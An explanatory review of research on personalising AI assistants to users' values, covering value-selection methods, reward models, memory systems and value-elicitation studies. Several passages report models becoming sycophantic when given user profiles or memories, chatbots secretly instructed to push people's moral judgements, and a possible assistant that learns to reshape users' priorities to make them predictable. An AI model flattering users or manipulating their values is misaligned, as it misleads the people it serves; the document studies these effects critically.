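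An earlier stage of the interview helps explain why a model can seem to understand someone better than it does. A model answered questions that participants might ask a new friend, writing on each participant's behalf, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.8, and those based only on their questionnaire scores 4.6. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.7, partly because they were agreeable and vague, while answers meant to express the opposite of the person's values averaged 2.3. Participants could therefore recognise clearly wrong answers, but were much less able to tell good answers from bland ones.

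The ratings also combined an answer's content with its style. Participants commented on style more than on anything else, and the chat-based answers reproduced the participants' tone, favourite phrases and personal details, such as one woman's fear of heights. An assistant can copy all of these without knowing which of two conflicting values a person would put first.

The model's explanations made its accuracy even harder to judge. When the participant who had given national security a 5 read the model's reason for its 2, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent argument may have persuaded him to give up his own view. Yun and colleagues treat the case as an example of people relying too much on a machine's judgement. Either way, he agreed after reading the argument, so his agreement isn't an independent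 check on the model.

Testing whether the inferred profile predicts the person's later decisions would be a better check, but Yun and colleagues did not do this. Su and colleagues found that hour-long interviews didn't help GPT-5 predict choices in dilemmas, which is discouraging.

Past conversations may be more useful as a record of a user's circumstances. Participants were often struck by how many details of their lives the model had correctly identified. From the job-offer user's chats, an assistant might learn what the partner does for a living, whether the couple have debts, and how they coped the last time they lived apart. It could then skip those questions and ask about the conflict between the job and the partner. It would treat anything the user has never mentioned as unknown.

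## How should a user's values shape an answer without turning it into flattery?

An assistant that has learned a user's values still has to decide which of them are relevant to the question. A user may love nature deeply, but that may have nothing to do with a job offer in another city. The assistant also has to keep the user's values from affecting its estimates of facts that don't depend on them, such as how likely the user's partner is to find work there.

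### Choosing which values to use

In November 2026, Poole and Jahanbakhsh published a method for selecting values. They wanted a reply to reflect the user's priorities, and were not trying to predict what the user would choose or to win their agreement. The method has four steps:

1. The user fills in Schwartz's questionnaire, which gives each of the 19 values a score above or below zero, the user's own average.
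2. A language model reads the question and rates how relevant each value is: 1 if it is central, 0.5 if it is partly involved and 0 if it is not involved. These ratings are the same for every user.
3. For each value, the program multiplies the user's score by the relevance rating.
4. The two values with the highest products go into the assistant's prompt, with short definitions and an instruction to make the recommendation consistent with them. The prompt also names up to two relevant values on which the user has a negative score, and tells the assistant to give them lower priority.

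If every relevance rating is 0, as it might be for a request to convert a file, the assistant answers without the profile.

Here is how the method might handle the job offer for two users, with invented scores:

| Value | Relevance | First user's score | Product | Second user's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for nature | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Achievement | 1 | 0.9 | **0.9** | −0.4 | −0.4 |
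| Self-direction in action | 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.5** | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Caring for those close to one | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | **0.7** |
| Being dependable | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.1 | **1.1** |
| Personal security | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Power through wealth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The first user scores highest on nature, but that value is left out because it is irrelevant. The assistant is told to favour achievement and self-direction and give less priority to dependability and personal security. For the second user, it is told to favour dependability and caring over achievement and wealth.

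The example also exposes some weaknesses. The first user cares about their partner more than about most things, but caring scores 0.1 too low to be among their top two values, so the assistant never receives it. The assistant does receive dependability as a low priority, although its score of −0.2 is only just below this user's average, and they may still think it important. For the user whose family has always lived in the same town, a relevance rating of 0 would remove tradition from consideration, however high their score for it.

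Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two values partly because one of their other techniques became less effective and less coherent with more than two at once, and they wanted every version to use the same number.

### How well the selected values came through

To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 dilemmas, each setting two of Schwartz's values against each other. They used most of these for training and kept 132 for the final test. They also chose 152 profiles from their survey of 959 people, eight for each value and as different from one another as possible. Each personalised version of the assistant answered every test dilemma for every profile, which made 20,064 answers per version. The version given no information about the user produced 1,320 answers. They instructed the main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to take a clear side in two to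 four sentences.

GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The researchers compared the order of these ratings with the order of the user's priorities, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4o separately graded how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation.

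| What the model was given | Match with the user's priorities | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts added almost nothing. Selected values did better than the full profile, including on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.35 against 0.21). But the benefit may have come more from telling the model which values to play down than from shortening the list. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the lower-priority values from the prompt, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile.

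The methods in the last two rows also change the model itself. For activation steering, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on answers that expressed a value with its activity on answers that did not, then added the difference as the model wrote. For fine-tuning, they used DPO to train a small add-on for each value. Both methods brought the answers closer to the user's priorities but lowered the marks for logic. The judge may have been too harsh, because 52 people who rated a sample of the answers gave the fine-tuned version 3.88 and the unpersonalised one 4.10.

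Self-enhancement values were the hardest to express. Even with fine-tuning, the match was 0.41 for people whose top value was power over others and 0.43 for those who put achievement first, compared with 0.56 for dependability and 0.61 for nature. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models lean by default towards caution and concern for others, so the ambitious user with the job offer would probably get a less fitting answer than the dependable one.

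These results show that a model can emphasise chosen values, at least as judged by another model. In a check with 51 people, readers also noticed a small difference, rating the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in personalised answers and 4.44 in ordinary ones. The study doesn't show that users got better advice, because nobody in it received advice on a problem of their own. The measure could even give good advice a lower score. For example, a reply that told the ambitious user what their partner would lose by the move would express more caring, and so might match the user's profile less well.

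### Can a reward model follow a profile?

A developer could also give the profile to a reward model, which would score answers for one user at a time. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can do this. They created 288 artificial users by combining each of 18 value profiles, taken from people who had answered the World Values Survey, with each of 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and wordy or concise. Each full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style.

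Ghate and colleagues tested whether models could use a user's profile to pick which of two answers to a question suited that user. The models were four general language models acting as judges and two purpose-built reward models, all now dated. The best model was right about 75% of the time when given the full profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%.

The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time it was given the relevant statements. The figure therefore shows that the questions could be answered, and the gap of about 25 points shows how much harder they became when a model had to find those statements among 200 others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's selection step is meant to avoid this difficulty, though it depends on another model to judge relevance.

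Ghate and colleagues also had models choose between an answer that took the user's side on an issue in a style the user disliked and one in the user's preferred style that fitted their values less well. When not told which mattered more, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points on average. They still favoured style when the user's profile contained only four statements about values and four about style, so the number of value statements was not the cause.

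Suppose the dependable user likes warm, brief replies. A reward model with this bias might score a warm, brief reply that recommends moving above a blunt, detailed reply that recommends staying. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to match the user's preferred style before it learned to give them good advice.

### When a model knows whom it is talking to

Training on users' ratings can make an assistant flatter people, but so can giving it information about the user, even without any change to its training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this using real conversations from 38 American students, who spent two weeks asking a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI model. Each student sent 90 messages on average.

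The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The forum's users had decided each time that the person asking was in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile a model had extracted from them. GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

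| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

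The results for GPT 5.1 show that the increase is not inevitable, although the model still sided with the user in 41% of cases even without any information about them. The results for Llama 4 Scout are less certain because the researchers had to discard 38% of the student conversations, in which the model produced gibberish.

In three of the models, a short memory profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile. A developer might therefore reduce the problem by changing a few sentences in the prompt, though the study did not test this.

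Some of the extra agreement could be legitimate, since whether someone was wrong to skip a family tradition depends partly on values, and Reddit's users may not share the student's. But if the models were adapting to the students' values, they should have agreed more with the students they understood better. Jain and colleagues measured understanding for two models by asking students how accurately each had described their personality, and found no significant link between these ratings and sycophancy. Three of the models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user.

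The result was different when students rated how closely two models' political explanations reflected their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference to these ratings on average, but the ratings were higher when the model had worked out the student's views. Each extra point for how well the model understood those views, on a five-point scale, was associated with a rise in the rating of 0.20 points out of 4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. An assistant can therefore slant an explanation towards a user's views without telling them that they are right.

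### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Agreement is often correct, so a test that counts all of it as flattery will overstate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as flattery only when the user's claim called for a correction or qualification. It treated claims based on religion or values separately from factual ones, since evidence cannot simply refute them. Its test used 3,298 messages, each written to elicit a model's agreement with a particular invented person.

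Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the fit between the person and the claim, not just to the presence of a profile. Long conversations about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, whereas unrelated conversations had increased sycophancy in some of the models Jain and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the conflict.

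Information about the user can also make a model more likely to challenge them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had nine models answer 250 requests for personal advice with and without a description of an invented user. A judge model compared the two answers and rated the personalised one more emotionally validating 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time. But the personalised answer more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time.

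In another 250 cases, where Reddit users had blamed the person asking, the descriptions didn't change how the models assigned blame. They also didn't systematically increase agreement with factual errors. In long arguments, a description alone didn't make the one model tested concede significantly more often, but it conceded more when its opponent argued from personal experience.

Kelley and Riedl's user descriptions combined random traits, such as age, education and personality, and were not matched to the questions, so they gave a model little indication of what the user wanted to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, by contrast, tailored each message to the person in the profile. Both studies used invented users, so neither shows how often flattery occurs in ordinary use. Kelley and Riedl's results do show that a model can become warmer without becoming more compliant, though they acknowledge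 that a user might still mistake the warmth for agreement.

### What memory systems add

A memory system stores information from past conversations and retrieves some of it when the user asks something new. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such systems make assistants personalise too much. Its 1,700 questions concern 20 people whose long conversations came from an existing dataset. They test for three faults: mentioning the user's details when they are irrelevant, giving much the same answer to different questions, and sycophancy.

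The researchers combined six models with four memory systems and compared each combination with the same model without memory. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%. These figures make memory look worse than it is, because a model without memory has no personal details to bring up and so scores almost perfectly on the first fault.

The questions containing false statements are more informative. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting those statements fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. Both are older models, but the memories made them more likely to accept statements they would otherwise have challenged.

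Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to irrelevant memories. The memory systems retrieved memories even when none were related to the question, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or condensing the memories before the model answered improved scores by up to 20%. However, the most helpful methods often made the assistant up to 8.5% worse at recalling things it needed.

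A memory can also mislead if the system left out important context. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had simulated users express plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Sycophancy was up to 40% higher with a memory system than when the model could read the original conversation, mainly, it seemed, because the systems saved snippets of what the user had said and dropped the context that corrected them. For example, the job-offer user might once have said that they could leave their flat without paying a penalty, and the assistant might have explained that they couldn't. If the system saved only the user's remark, the assistant could later underestimate the cost of moving.

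*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found a related fault, in which profiles and past conversations biased models towards false answers that suited the user.

### Adapting the advice without altering the facts

These experiments support a distinction between what an outcome is worth to a user and how likely it is. The user's values legitimately affect what it is worth, and so can guide which considerations an answer emphasizes and what it recommends, but they have no bearing on how likely it is.

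Suppose the best available evidence gives the partner a 40% chance of finding suitable work in the new city. With invented numbers, the two users might value the outcomes like this:

| User | Moving, if the partner finds work | Moving, if not | Moving, on average | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts achievement first | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Puts dependability first | 8 | −6 | −0.4 | 4 |

The assistant can advise the first user to move and the second to stay, while telling both that the chance is 40%. Suppose the second user is excited about the job and hopes to hear that everything will work out. If the assistant puts the chance at 90%, moving appears to be worth 6.6 to them on average and to be the better option. The advice has then changed because the assistant changed a fact, even though the user's values are the same.

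Developers have partly adopted this kind of limit. OpenAI commits in its Model Spec not to let personalisation in ChatGPT override any principle ranked above a "guideline". Gârbacea's bounded personalisation would likewise keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone.

An answer can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. If the assistant's prompt ranks dependability low among the user's values, it might describe a job's salary and career prospects accurately but never mention that the user's partner would have to give up their own job. The user still needs to know this, even if it matters less to them. A user's values can justify giving a fact less space, but they don't justify omitting one that could change the decision.

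Moral questions are harder because they may have no factual answer to protect. OP-Bench penalises a model for always taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh reward answers that follow the user's priorities, so the same reply could do well on one test and badly on the other. One way to reconcile them is to use the user's values to recommend a choice, but not to excuse how the user treated other people. The first user's ambition is a good reason to recommend the job, but not to tell them they were right to accept it without asking their partner, whose interests count whatever the user's priorities are.

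Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could detect its own sycophancy by comparing its answer with one written without the user's context. In the job example, the two answers could reasonably recommend different things. But if the answer written without the context put the partner's chance of finding work at 40% and the answer written with it put the chance at 90%, and the context contained no new evidence about the partner's prospects, the assistant should correct the 90% figure before replying.

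## Does asking people about their values change those values?

An assistant may affect how much a user cares about certain facts even if it gets every fact right. To ask about a job offer, for example, it has to mention something, perhaps the salary or the partner's friends, and the user will have that in mind when they answer. If people construct their deeper priorities while answering, as raters often construct their preferences, a value profile taken from a conversation may partly reflect what the assistant mentioned.

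### A chat that recommended nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai ran the most direct test in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026). They gave 200 American adults three real requests for advice. One came from someone deciding whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay with a partner who likes living in their current one. After writing advice on each request, participants answered a different 19 of the 57 items in Schwartz's questionnaire.

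Participants did the first and third tasks without AI. In the second, 150 participants discussed the request with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 with each, before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. Every conversation began with the same question about what was worth considering, and participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text about the request instead.

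The main measure was:

personal focus = average for openness to change and self-enhancement − average for conservation and self-transcendence

| Model | Rise in personal focus, compared with the control group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

The effect size divides the rise by how much people's scores typically differed at the start, so the scores of ChatGPT's users rose by about half that typical difference. By the end of the third task, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of that narrowing came from the control group, whose scores kept rising while the other groups' scores fell.

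Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift, rising by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Participants rated success and power higher, which lowered the relative position of their other values, but they didn't report caring much less about other people.

A shift of this size could change the advice a user gets. Suppose the user with the job offer scores 0.3 for achievement and 0.6 for dependability before a chat. If achievement rises by 0.55, it overtakes dependability, and an assistant that selects a user's top values would put the career first. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile collected straight after a conversation may partly reflect priorities that the conversation brought to mind. But they didn't score which option participants' advice favoured, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift changed anyone's recommendation.

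### What the control group rules out

The control group read the same requests, wrote advice and answered the same questionnaires, so none of these activities can explain the difference. They also read text from an AI assistant, so simply reading such text cannot explain it either.

The chat groups spent longer on the second task, though, typically about 13 minutes compared with 9, and they had to type out their thoughts. A few more minutes of active thinking might have moved their priorities without any AI, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. Also, the fixed text only restated considerations already in the request, while the live models could raise new ones.

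All three models moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues connect this with evidence that commercial models tend to express values common in Western, educated and rich societies. But thinking longer about these particular requests might also lead people to favour the person asking for advice. The three groups would then have moved together even if the models had no bias. A group that spent the same time answering written questions, or talking to another person, would help distinguish these explanations.

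Participants were also advising strangers, and the models weren't eliciting participants' values, so the experiment is indirect evidence about an assistant that interviews users about their own decisions. A personal stake might make people's views harder to change, or it might lead to longer conversations that change those views more.

### Why GATE found no shift

Li and colleagues, who developed GATE, looked for a similar influence in 2023 and saw none. They compared people who had answered a language model's questions with people who had written a statement of their preferences. For each test case, such as a story about stealing bread, similar shares of the two groups answered yes.

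This doesn't contradict the newer result, because Li and colleagues recorded verdicts on particular cases, while Rahman and colleagues recorded how important people considered general values. Someone can come to care more about success without changing their mind about stealing bread.

GATE's test also compared different people instead of following the same people over time, so it could miss changes that cancelled out. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 would take the job. If the questions lead 10 of those 60 to decline it and 10 of the other 40 to accept, 60 people would still take it, although 20 have changed their answers.

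Small samples made modest shifts hard to detect. Each domain had roughly 25 people who wrote statements and 75 who answered a model's questions. With groups this small, the margin of error for a single case is more than 20 percentage points when opinion is evenly split, although a consistent shift across many cases would be easier to see. Writing a statement may itself change people's views, and the comparison couldn't reveal a change that both activities caused.

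### Earlier attempts to move people's values

Psychologists have tried for decades to change people's reported values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 such experiments and found mostly small to medium effects. The shift after chatting with a model was similar in size, even though the models were not instructed to cause one.

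Some earlier experiments used heavy-handed methods, such as showing people invented rankings of their peers' values or asking them to think about their own death. Others did little more than ask a question. Maio and Olson had students list reasons why values such as concern for others were or were not important to them, and the students then rated those values higher. They think this happened because people seldom examine values that everyone around them shares, and so have few reasons ready when asked. An assistant that asks a user why loyalty matters might therefore make it more important to them.

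Only two of the 25 experiments tested whether changes lasted for weeks. In one, students spent 30 minutes reading and writing about the benefits of helping others, and an effect was still detectable four weeks later (d = 0.43). In the other, people imagined how they would feel if they lived up to each value. After three months, the increase remained for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Most participants across the review were undergraduates, and Russo and colleagues note that unsuccessful experiments may have gone unpublished.

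A chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements may have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to push their ratings towards the other end of the scale. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants hadn't discussed in moral terms barely changed.

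When people repeat their ratings, very high and very low ones tend to drift towards the middle, the same direction the chatbot was pushing. The comparison acts had average ratings near the middle already, so their averages couldn't show much of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the drift as the explanation.

Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts each time, and people may have remembered their answers. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after people had moved on to a different problem. These differences may partly explain why the effects of persuasion appeared to last while those of open-ended discussion appeared to fade. Neither study followed people who have such conversations every week, and Russo and colleagues expect lasting change to be more likely when an experience is repeated.

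### Reflection or influence?

Suppose the user with the job offer begins by saying that family comes first. After ten minutes of questions, they say that what really matters is that neither partner feels forced to give in. The conversation may have helped them understand their own values or led them to adopt someone else's.

Klingefjord and colleagues defend the first possibility, arguing that people's values "change productively over time" as people meet new situations and notice things they had overlooked. Their standard for improvement comes from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. A new value is wiser than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value either clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other values. The user's second answer could meet this standard because it explains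 what "family comes first" was meant to protect and gives more guidance about the job.

On this view, an assistant that tried to leave people's values untouched would hold people to their first answer. That answer also depends on circumstances, such as the wording of a form or the user's day at work. Participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' study said they had a better idea of what was important to them afterward.

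Reflection may also make people harder to manipulate. In one experiment that Russo and colleagues reviewed, some students wrote down reasons for or against equality before reading an essay that attacked it. They then rated equality as more important than a control group did (d = 0.57).

Rahman and colleagues argue, in contrast, that "non-directive support can still be normatively directional". An assistant may leave the decision to the user, but it still chooses which considerations to raise, how to describe them and how long to spend on each. An assistant that asked three questions about the career and one about the partner would influence the user without giving any advice.

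*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that framing alone can change people's preferences. In the study, 336 Americans each discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots, which all gave the same facts. One chatbot appealed to values that favoured cuts, another to values that favoured increases, and the third was neutral. People's preferences moved in the direction of the framing on average, but some people moved the other way. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases.

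Users can't easily check for this influence by asking themselves whether they agree with their new answer, because they will judge it by their new priorities. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants who liked the models more weren't measurably more likely to have shifted, so satisfaction ratings wouldn't have revealed who was affected. Teng and colleagues found that people rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. They conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, though participants could have noticed it and not minded.

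An assistant might even learn to change users' values. Li and colleagues point to earlier research on systems that make people's behaviour easier to predict. If a developer rewards an assistant for how well its value profiles predict users' choices, the assistant could earn the reward by asking questions that leave users with simpler priorities.

If several popular assistants lean the same way, they could shift many people's values in the same direction. A defender of reflection can reply that no source of advice is neutral, since friends and counsellors also choose what to mention, but a person's friends usually lean in different directions.

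The user's reasons for a change in their values are better evidence of reflection than how long the change lasts. If they can name a fact or an experience that changed their mind, and it still convinces them after they have heard the other side, the change looks more like reflection. A shift that disappears by the next task is hard to call learning, which counts against a favourable reading of Rahman and colleagues' result. But duration alone doesn't show reflection, since the changes that Teng and colleagues' chatbot deliberately caused were still there after two weeks.

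### Checking whether an answer is stable

People also change their answers when no assistant is involved. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and their details to make repeated cases harder to recognise. In controversial cases, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time. A changed answer about the job would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant had caused it.

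Asking people "are you sure?" right after they choose does little to reveal this. In one of the two studies, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even in the controversial cases.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some relied on fewer details about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an assistant should follow their earlier choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices alone can't show which is true, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons, and suggest pointing out inconsistencies to some people.

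Researchers have tested parts of several practical checks, but mostly for other purposes:

| Check | What researchers have tested | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question in other words | Ghafouri and colleagues found that rewording a request sometimes changed a rater's score sharply | Whether this detects an assistant's influence |
| Ask again later | Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues measured how often moral choices change over days | Whether waiting leads to better advice |
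| Show opposed considerations | Wise and colleagues found that opposite framings moved people in opposite directions on average | Whether showing both to the same person cancels the effect |
| Let the user correct a summary | Wojtowicz and colleagues found that corrections improved predictions in moral dilemmas | Whether corrections undo a shift that has already happened |

Telling a model to stay neutral is not enough to make it show opposing considerations, because Rahman and colleagues' models had such instructions and people's priorities still shifted. An assistant could list the best reasons on each side at similar length and vary which side comes first, though someone would still have to decide which reasons are best.

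Corrections are a weak safeguard if the user makes them at the end of the conversation. A user whose priorities have just moved towards their career may find a career-centred summary accurate and leave it uncorrected. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay. For the job offer, the assistant could begin by asking how much pay the user would give up to be home every night, then ask again the next day. If the two answers differ, it could show the user both and ask what changed.

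## What should a designer weigh before building an assistant that asks?

Asking the job-offer user the same question on two days takes more of their time, and the assistant has to store the first answer overnight. A designer has to weigh these drawbacks against the alternatives, which are treating everyone alike, letting users write down what they want, or inferring a profile from past chats. Commercial products already combine these approaches. *Offscript* (2025) lists four ways in which leading developers let users personalise a model: custom instructions, chat history, a choice of style, and a form for personal details.

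| Design | User effort | Fit to the case at hand | Privacy | Power to see and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default for everyone | None at first, but users must correct answers that don't suit them | Good where most people want the same thing, poor where their values conflict | Needs no record of the user | Nothing personal to correct, but the default's assumptions are hard to see |
| Settings page or written statement | A few minutes, plus updates | Good for style, often too general to settle a conflict | Holds only what the user chose to write | High, because the user wrote it |
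| Questions within the task | A little each time | Potentially the best, if the questions concern the actual trade-off | Can be limited to what the decision needs, and deleted afterwards | High for the answers, lower for how the assistant used them |
| Profile inferred from past chats | Almost none until it is wrong | Good on circumstances, weak on priorities | Reuses things the user said for other purposes | Depends on what the product shows |

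A designer can combine these approaches, for instance by using the default for code and recipes and asking only about decisions like the job offer. For such decisions, questions within the task seem best in theory. In practice, that depends on whether users will answer them and on what the assistant keeps afterwards.

### How many questions will people answer?

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, gave paid participants a product description to read, then had a shopping system find the product by asking them questions. Participants answered yes, no or not sure, saw pictures of the 16 most likely products after each answer, and could stop whenever they liked. The system corrected mistaken answers for 53 people without telling them, and used the answers as given for another 48.

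| Result | Mistakes corrected | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People don't seem to have a fixed limit on how many questions they will answer. They answered more when the system was doing badly, but more of them gave up because they were tired and fewer found it helpful, so a long exchange doesn't mean users are enjoying it. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), a similar study, participants answered 15 questions on average, and 71% said they would be willing to answer between 10 and 20.

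Users will probably be less patient with an assistant that asks about their values than these participants were. The participants were paid and could see that they were getting closer to the right product. Their questions were also easy, and the median answering time was about five seconds. Deciding whether five more nights a week with a partner are worth $3,200 a year takes longer. Klingefjord and colleagues' participants typically needed 15 minutes to produce and discuss a values card, and few people would spend that long before getting any advice.

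In Zou and colleagues' study, between 12% and 17% of the answers to easy questions contradicted the description the participant had just read, though participants in the similar study were right 95% of the time. People are presumably no more reliable about their own priorities, so the assistant shouldn't base its advice about the job on one quick reply alone.

Some users would rather not answer questions. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) surveyed regular users of deep-research tools, which search many sources and write a report. Fewer than half wanted to steer the tool by answering follow-up questions, yet all but one saw value in the tool knowing more about them. They thought it could learn this best from papers they had written or read and from their project documents. Kirk and colleagues, however, found that people generally prefer being asked questions to being profiled.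 The deep-research users may differ because they had a better source to offer than their answers. People asking about a relationship rarely have such documents.

Questions also change how much effort people put in later. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants who had answered two questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged (against 61%), but also 52% of the faulty ones (against 39%). Most of the 180 participants had said that they always or often check details when they use AI. A designer who counts only the time spent answering will miss this increase in accepted errors. Designers could test listing the user's firm requirements beside the recommendation to make checking easier.

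### How many people open the settings?

Users only need to fill in a settings page once, but many never do. Software developers should be among the people most likely to adjust a tool. In a survey of developers who use AI coding assistants, *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 17.9% actively customised the settings, 50% changed a few, and 8.9% didn't know they could. These figures are self-reported, so they may overstate how much people customise.

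Users usually keep the default privacy settings. Google recorded people's web, app and YouTube activity unless they switched this off, and *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) reports that most participants had left it on. In a study of ten people, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) found that nobody working with an ordinary chatbot looked for the controls over memory and model training, which were available from the profile icon. When a panel showed the same controls beside the chat, eight people explored them and five used at least one.

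People who rarely use a control may still want it. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), an overwhelming majority of the people surveyed wanted some control over system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The most popular option, chosen by 20.2%, was to set a prompt according to their preferences without having to write one from scratch. The ten-person study suggests that the location of a control partly explains why people who want it don't use it. A question such as "Should I remember this for next time?" would reach the job-offer user when they could judge it, whereas a switch three menus away probably wouldn't.

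If most people keep the default, the designer in effect chooses for them. Turning an inferred profile on by default gives a company personal data from people who never considered the matter, but leaving it off means few people will benefit from it.

### What ChatGPT remembered about 80 people

The most widely used inferred profile is probably ChatGPT's memory. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected donated records from 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and Europe, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European law. The records held 2,050 memory entries, written during 1,058 conversations with 65 of them.

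The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The trigger words they list are English, and many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed requests in other languages. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study that searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, found that over 95% of entries followed no explicit request. It examined the archives of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

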